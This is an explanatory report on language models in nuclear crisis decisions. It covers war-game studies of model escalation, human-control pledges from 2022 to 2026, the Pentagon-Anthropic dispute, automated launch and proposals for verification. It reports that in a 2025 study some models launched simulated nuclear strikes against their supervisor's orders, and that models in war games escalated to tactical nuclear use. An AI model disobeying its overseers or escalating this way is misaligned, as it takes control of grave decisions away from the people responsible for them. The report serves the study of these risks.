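Real crises develop over many decisions, which a multiple-choice question cannot capture. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice in advance. Actions ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

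In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made an already extreme choice more severe. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This matters for missile warning, where there is always a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different plots, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot.

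### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

| | Jensen and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend one action | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns |
| Countries | Real | Fictional |
| Size | About 380,000 answers, with every question asked five times | 21 games |
| Nuclear use | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model | At least one tactical use in 95% of games |

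Part of the gap in the last row arises because one study counts answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. For 95 percent of games to include it, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 percent. The models in Payne's games were therefore more likely to use nuclear weapons on a given choice than those in the benchmark, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

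The rules of Payne's simulation probably account for some of the rest. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that learned from earlier turns would have found that escalating improved its position.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players take part in a war game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own goals and wrote their own moves, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the assigned objective causes the escalation. Others blame training texts that contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson cannot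 rule out that explanation because they ran each version of the game only a few times.

If they are right, that is only partly reassuring, because a government that consults a model in a crisis will usually have an objective and will probably include it in the prompt. Some evidence also suggests that instructions do not reliably restrain a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

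Most of these studies tested models that developers had replaced by late 2026. Newer models may behave better or worse, and Fitoussi's results suggest that even models released together can differ.

### Judging a threat is a different task

Recommending a response is a different task from judging whether an attack is under way. None of these studies tested a model on satellite or radar data, so they provide no evidence about how well a model would recognise a false alarm, or about the classifiers that sort infrared signals.

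The forecasts in Payne's games come closest to attack assessment, because each model had to predict what its opponent would do. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale of actions that runs up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression, which in attack assessment would lead to missed attacks, while Gemini tended to expect too much, which would lead to false alarms.

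The forecasts were least reliable when an opponent's behaviour changed. In one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's repeated failure to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes. A model that learns from an adversary's past restraint may be right almost every time and still fail to predict when that restraint will end.

Researchers could test for bias in assessment more directly by giving a model identical sensor reports and changing only the country named as having launched the missile. They could ask the model to estimate how closely the signal resembles a missile and, separately, the prior probability that the country would attack. Strategic differences between countries could justify a change in the second estimate, but a change in the first would suggest bias.

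### Whether a model that only summarises is safer

Supporters of military AI reply that nobody intends to let a language model decide. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help officials understand how a crisis might escalate, but that responsible leaders cannot hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tangermann's *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes* reports that Payne also doubts anyone would realistically hand it over. Marines in the Pacific have already used a language model for the more modest job of sorting through foreign intelligence and alerting their superiors to local threats, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*.

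The ship incident shows the limits of this reply. The chatbot had no authority over any forces and recommended no operation. It answered a question about a document and helped write a report, but its error still put aircraft in the air. During that war, the factual claim that a ship was carrying "parts for a nuclear weapons programme" was enough to start an operation. Slovic and Lin (2026) make the same point about nuclear decisions in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that AI can add to the danger simply by reinforcing leaders' blind spots and giving them more information than they can absorb.

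The supporters still have a good argument, because people could stop the operation and did. Analysts also make serious mistakes without AI, as American agencies did in 1984 when they dismissed Soviet fears of an attack. Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would need the rates of false reports with and without chatbots.

But the officials who stopped the boarding had time to reread the report while the ship was still at sea. Blair's schedule gives a president only about seven minutes to deliberate, and the staff drafting the briefing have even less time to check it. If a language model helps them, its software would have to attach the relevant satellite or radar report to each sentence as the model writes it, and mark any sentence without one.

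## Promises of human control over nuclear decisions, 2022 to 2026

Most government promises about AI and nuclear weapons do not clearly cover a language model that drafts a president's briefing, because the model cannot launch anything. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements on human control by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Some of these promises cover only the decision to use a weapon, while a few also cover the information behind that decision, where AI is most likely to be used.

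### The British, French and American texts of 2022

In June 2022 the British government promised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. A minister later repeated the promise almost word for word, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*. The promise covers who controls the weapons but does not specify how ministers would learn that an attack is under way.

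Six weeks later France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover satellite warning, attack assessment and the briefing. The commitment is political, so no court could enforce it.

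The United States made the same promise in October in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), but used the phrase "human 'in the loop'". A posture review sets out one administration's policy, and a later president can drop it without asking Congress. The Trump administration kept this policy, and its report to the treaty's 2026 conference again promised a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions.

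Chris McGuire, who proposed a statement on AI and nuclear decisions while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials had found the idea odd and that it got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. He thinks the resulting American promise limits AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons. He considers it "profoundly wrong" to interpret the policy as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control, because he expects AI to be very useful in early warning.

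### China, Congress and the United Nations

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not mention AI systems that inform that decision. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement. He still considered it a success that both governments had published the same sentence, because China rarely commits itself on nuclear policy.

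Weeks later, the U.S. Congress put a version of the principle into law in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act. The section states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. It also supports using AI to strengthen early-warning networks. It creates no penalty and requires no reports. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the text, describes the provision as ensuring that AI will strengthen human decision-making. This description overstates the provision, which says only that AI "should" not compromise safeguards.

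Section 1638 may restrict what happens after the president's order more than the Biden-Xi sentence does. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a strike plan and leaves autonomous weapons to find and hit the individual targets. This satisfies the Biden-Xi sentence because a person decided to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi thinks the phrase "positive human actions" in Section 1638 might also require commanders further down the chain to take part.

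Draft legislation from 2026 is firmer but still narrow. In March, Senator Slotkin's office proposed prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons (*AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a similar ban in its draft of the defence act for 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft bans AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt another senator's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Liang describes the draft's passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

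The UN General Assembly has adopted non-binding resolutions on military AI and, separately, on AI in nuclear command and control. Replies to the military AI resolution show why a binding text would be difficult to negotiate. Pakistan supported "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urged every nuclear power to endorse it. Russia called human control an important constraint on military AI, but opposed putting that phrase into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. In 2026 Russia reported, without giving details, that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

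The latest statements come from President Trump's meetings with Xi. After their September 2026 summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government had put this into a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Bessent's version covers more kinds of decision than the 2024 sentence, but it is weaker evidence of what China accepted.

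### A president who sees only what software has chosen

Suppose a satellite detects a hot plume. One program scores it as a missile and another matches it to a faint radar echo. A language model drafts the briefing and leaves out an analyst's doubt. Nobody checks any of this before the president reads the briefing, thinks for several minutes and personally orders a launch.

| Text | Who is bound, and how | What it covers | Effect on this case |
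|---|---|---|---|
| British strategy, June 2022 | UK government, politically | Political control of the weapons | Ignores it |
| Joint paper, July 2022 | France, UK and US, politically | Informing and executing decisions | Forbids it, on a natural reading |
| US posture review, October 2022; repeated in 2026 | US executive, until a president changes it | Informing and executing decisions | Forbids it, but a token check might be enough |
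| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | US and China, politically | The decision to use weapons | Ignores it |
| Section 1638, for 2025 | US policy in law, with no penalty | Weapons, orders and the execution of decisions | Permits it, and welcomes AI in early warning |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Would bind the Pentagon | The decision to launch or detonate | Permits it |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | US and China, with no written text | Military decisions made with AI | Permits it, since a person decides |

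The two texts that forbid this case would be easy to satisfy. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop covers weapons that need a person to select and authorise each target. A program that scores infrared signals has no target, so the definition does not cover what the person should do. An operator who pressed "confirm" after seeing only the program's score could count as in the loop. In 2003, the Army met its requirement for human control of Patriot in much the same way, by having soldiers sit at the screens.

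A stricter promise would require that someone who can reject the software's conclusion has seen the sensor data and had time to check it. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told The Washington Post that the question is how far AI will affect the human decision, not simply whether a person is present. A witness to the UK Parliament argued that human control over the use of nuclear weapons is not enough without attention to the information people receive.

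Narrow promises, which cover only the final decision, mostly forbid something that few governments want to do and leave the more likely uses of AI unregulated. There is still a reasonable case for them. Software has filtered warning data for decades, and a ban on every unchecked step could outlaw equipment that works well. A rule about the final decision is also easier to write than a rule about information, which has to specify which facts matter and what counts as checking them.

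### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the incoming missile

In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and that Anthropic's AI could stop them. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help because it prohibits the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

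Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports conflicting accounts of Amodei's reply to the Pentagon about a missile attack. People familiar with the administration said he replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract had allowed missile defence and similar uses. Landymore, in *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike*, relays The Washington Post's account, in which the threat is a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile and a defence official describes the reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

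No recording or transcript is public. The draft contracts could confirm what Anthropic had offered in writing, but not what Amodei said. Both accounts could be partly true if he suggested a call about a case the contract did not cover.

The dispute was part of a larger one over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, label the company a risk to the military supply chain, and invoke a Cold War law to compel its cooperation. Amodei refused, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

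The Pentagon is right that nobody can negotiate while a missile is in the air. Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that an interceptor in orbit might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Officials, unlike a company's chief executive, also answer to Congress and the courts for how they defend the country. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. One official told Albergotti that the Pentagon could not run operations "by exception".

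Anthropic argues that a supplier should not have to sell a product for work it considers the product unfit to do. McGuire notes that the company objected to fully autonomous weapons because the technology was not ready, and did not oppose them permanently. A developer often knows more than its customer about when a model fails. If the developer says nothing and the model then misidentifies an airliner, the developer shares responsibility for a failure it could foresee.

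The hypothetical attack gives the military and its supplier good reason to settle terms beforehand, but little reason to do without them. A supplier can reasonably decline a contract, exclude uses it has not tested and disclose the model's error rates. If it also had the right to approve each operation or switch the model off during one, it would have power over military decisions and would have to answer for attacks it failed to help stop. If the military insists on being allowed every lawful use, it takes on more of the responsibility for choosing a bad one, though the supplier still has to answer for faults it concealed.

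The public statements leave unclear whether an exception for "missile defense and similar uses" includes advising a president that an attack has begun, which is the question most relevant to missile warning. Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set such terms instead of leaving them to bargaining between a defence secretary and a company.

### Why a state might want to break its promise

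A government that automated a nuclear launch would break even the narrowest of these promises. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once switched on, the system monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not contact the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could instead use automation to support aggression.

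One argument for automatic nuclear launch comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. In the same way, a threat to start a nuclear war is easier to believe if a computer will launch automatically, because the leader can no longer back down.

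Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024 and 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit nuclear threat in which either Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Members of the public saw one version and MPs saw both.

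| Effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving control to Putin | First public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | 12 points higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, up from 11% | About 9 points fewer would support defying it |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | No significant difference |

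The second public study left out the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to defy it. The MPs, by contrast, thought a launch no more likely under automation but were more inclined to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control, or thought that the public would more easily forgive them for backing down.

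These results show a possible temptation, but not a large or reliable advantage. All the participants were British, and they answered questions about an imaginary crisis in which British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that it had removed people from the decision, for the same reason that it struggles to prove it has kept them involved.

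With automation, any false alarm could also lead to an attack, because nobody in Petrov's position could dismiss it. At the illustrative rate from Petrov's case of one false alarm in 1,000 days, a system left on for a 30-day crisis would have about a 3 percent chance of launching by mistake.

The incentive to automate also differs between countries. Some American commentators have called for a US version of Dead Hand, arguing that new weapons leave too little time to respond. McGuire sees little benefit, because the United States trusts its officers to carry out an order and has prepared for an attack that kills its leaders. He thinks Moscow automated partly because it trusted its officers less. If he is right, the states most tempted to automate may also be the ones whose promises of human control are hardest to check.

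### What would make the promises testable

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for using AI in nuclear operations. Several proposals would replace the general promise of human control with duties that someone could inspect.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main cost | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Officials rate each subsystem and test the riskiest ones hardest | Delay and scarce specialists | Outside reviewers repeat some of the tests |
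| Independent confirmation | The system reports high confidence only when two kinds of sensor agree through separate software | Minutes of decision time and duplicate equipment | Testers feed a false signal into one path during an exercise |
| Error-rate standard | Software must stay below set rates of misses and false alarms | Long tests, and some rates that nobody can prove | Testers use data the developers have never seen |
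| Recorded advice | The system stores what it showed, with its inputs and version | Secrets that an enemy could steal | Auditors compare the records with separate sensor archives |
| Launch notices and crisis lines | Governments announce tests and can call about an alarm | Time, and the risk of deception | Each side makes test calls and compares notices with its own satellite data |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office jointly run a risk assessment framework. Software that models ageing warheads would face less scrutiny than software that advises on an attack. Testers would try the riskier systems with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, conditions largely missing from the West Point experiment. One team spending three months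 on each of the more than 200 components of American nuclear command would need 50 years, so officials would have to decide early which systems to test fully.

Requiring independent confirmation would most directly address the risk that the president sees only what software has chosen. The requirement would have to cover the software as well as the sensors. On Blair's schedule, waiting for radar could leave the president as little as two minutes to decide, or none if a submarine fired from near the coast. The government would then have to either accept that it could not launch on warning in such cases or write an exception for the attacks in which officers have the least time to catch a mistake.

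An error-rate standard works well for common events such as single launches, but not for false reports of a mass attack. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program met a limit of one such report per century, testers would need about 300 years without one. Replaying ten years of sensor data 30 times would not help, because each replay would contain the same clouds and angles of sunlight. For the rarest and most dangerous errors, a standard would have to specify design features, such as separate data paths, instead of a measured rate. Testing also needs money, and the Senate draft would give much of this work on autonomous weapons and military AI to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

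Congress has come closest to acting on record-keeping. The Senate draft would require covered systems to keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would create a store of reports on failures and near misses. The House committee's version includes a programme to track and fix AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Neither account of the bills mentions advice to a president about an attack. Requiring records of such advice would be technically simple, but the records would reveal what American sensors can and cannot detect, so very few people could be allowed to read them.

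Most of these checks would work only inside one country. Foreign inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could replace its warning software as soon as they left. The Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command* considers a treaty on nuclear command systems unlikely and proposes a non-binding code instead. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) recommends regular reviews of nuclear safeguards and more openness about them, such as reports to Parliament in Britain. Other governments could not verify these reports, but they could question a country that stopped publishing them.

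Launch notices and crisis lines are easier to check than promises of human control because both governments take part. A warning crew that has been notified of a test is less likely to be alarmed by the launch. A call during an alarm is less conclusive, since a government that was attacking would probably deny it. A call would help more if a single missile had been launched by accident, because the other leader would have good reason to admit it and give the missile's course. In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States offered to help create secure lines between the capitals of the nuclear powers. A president with seven minutes to deliberate could use one only if the line, the interpreters and someone with authority at the other end were ready before the alarm.
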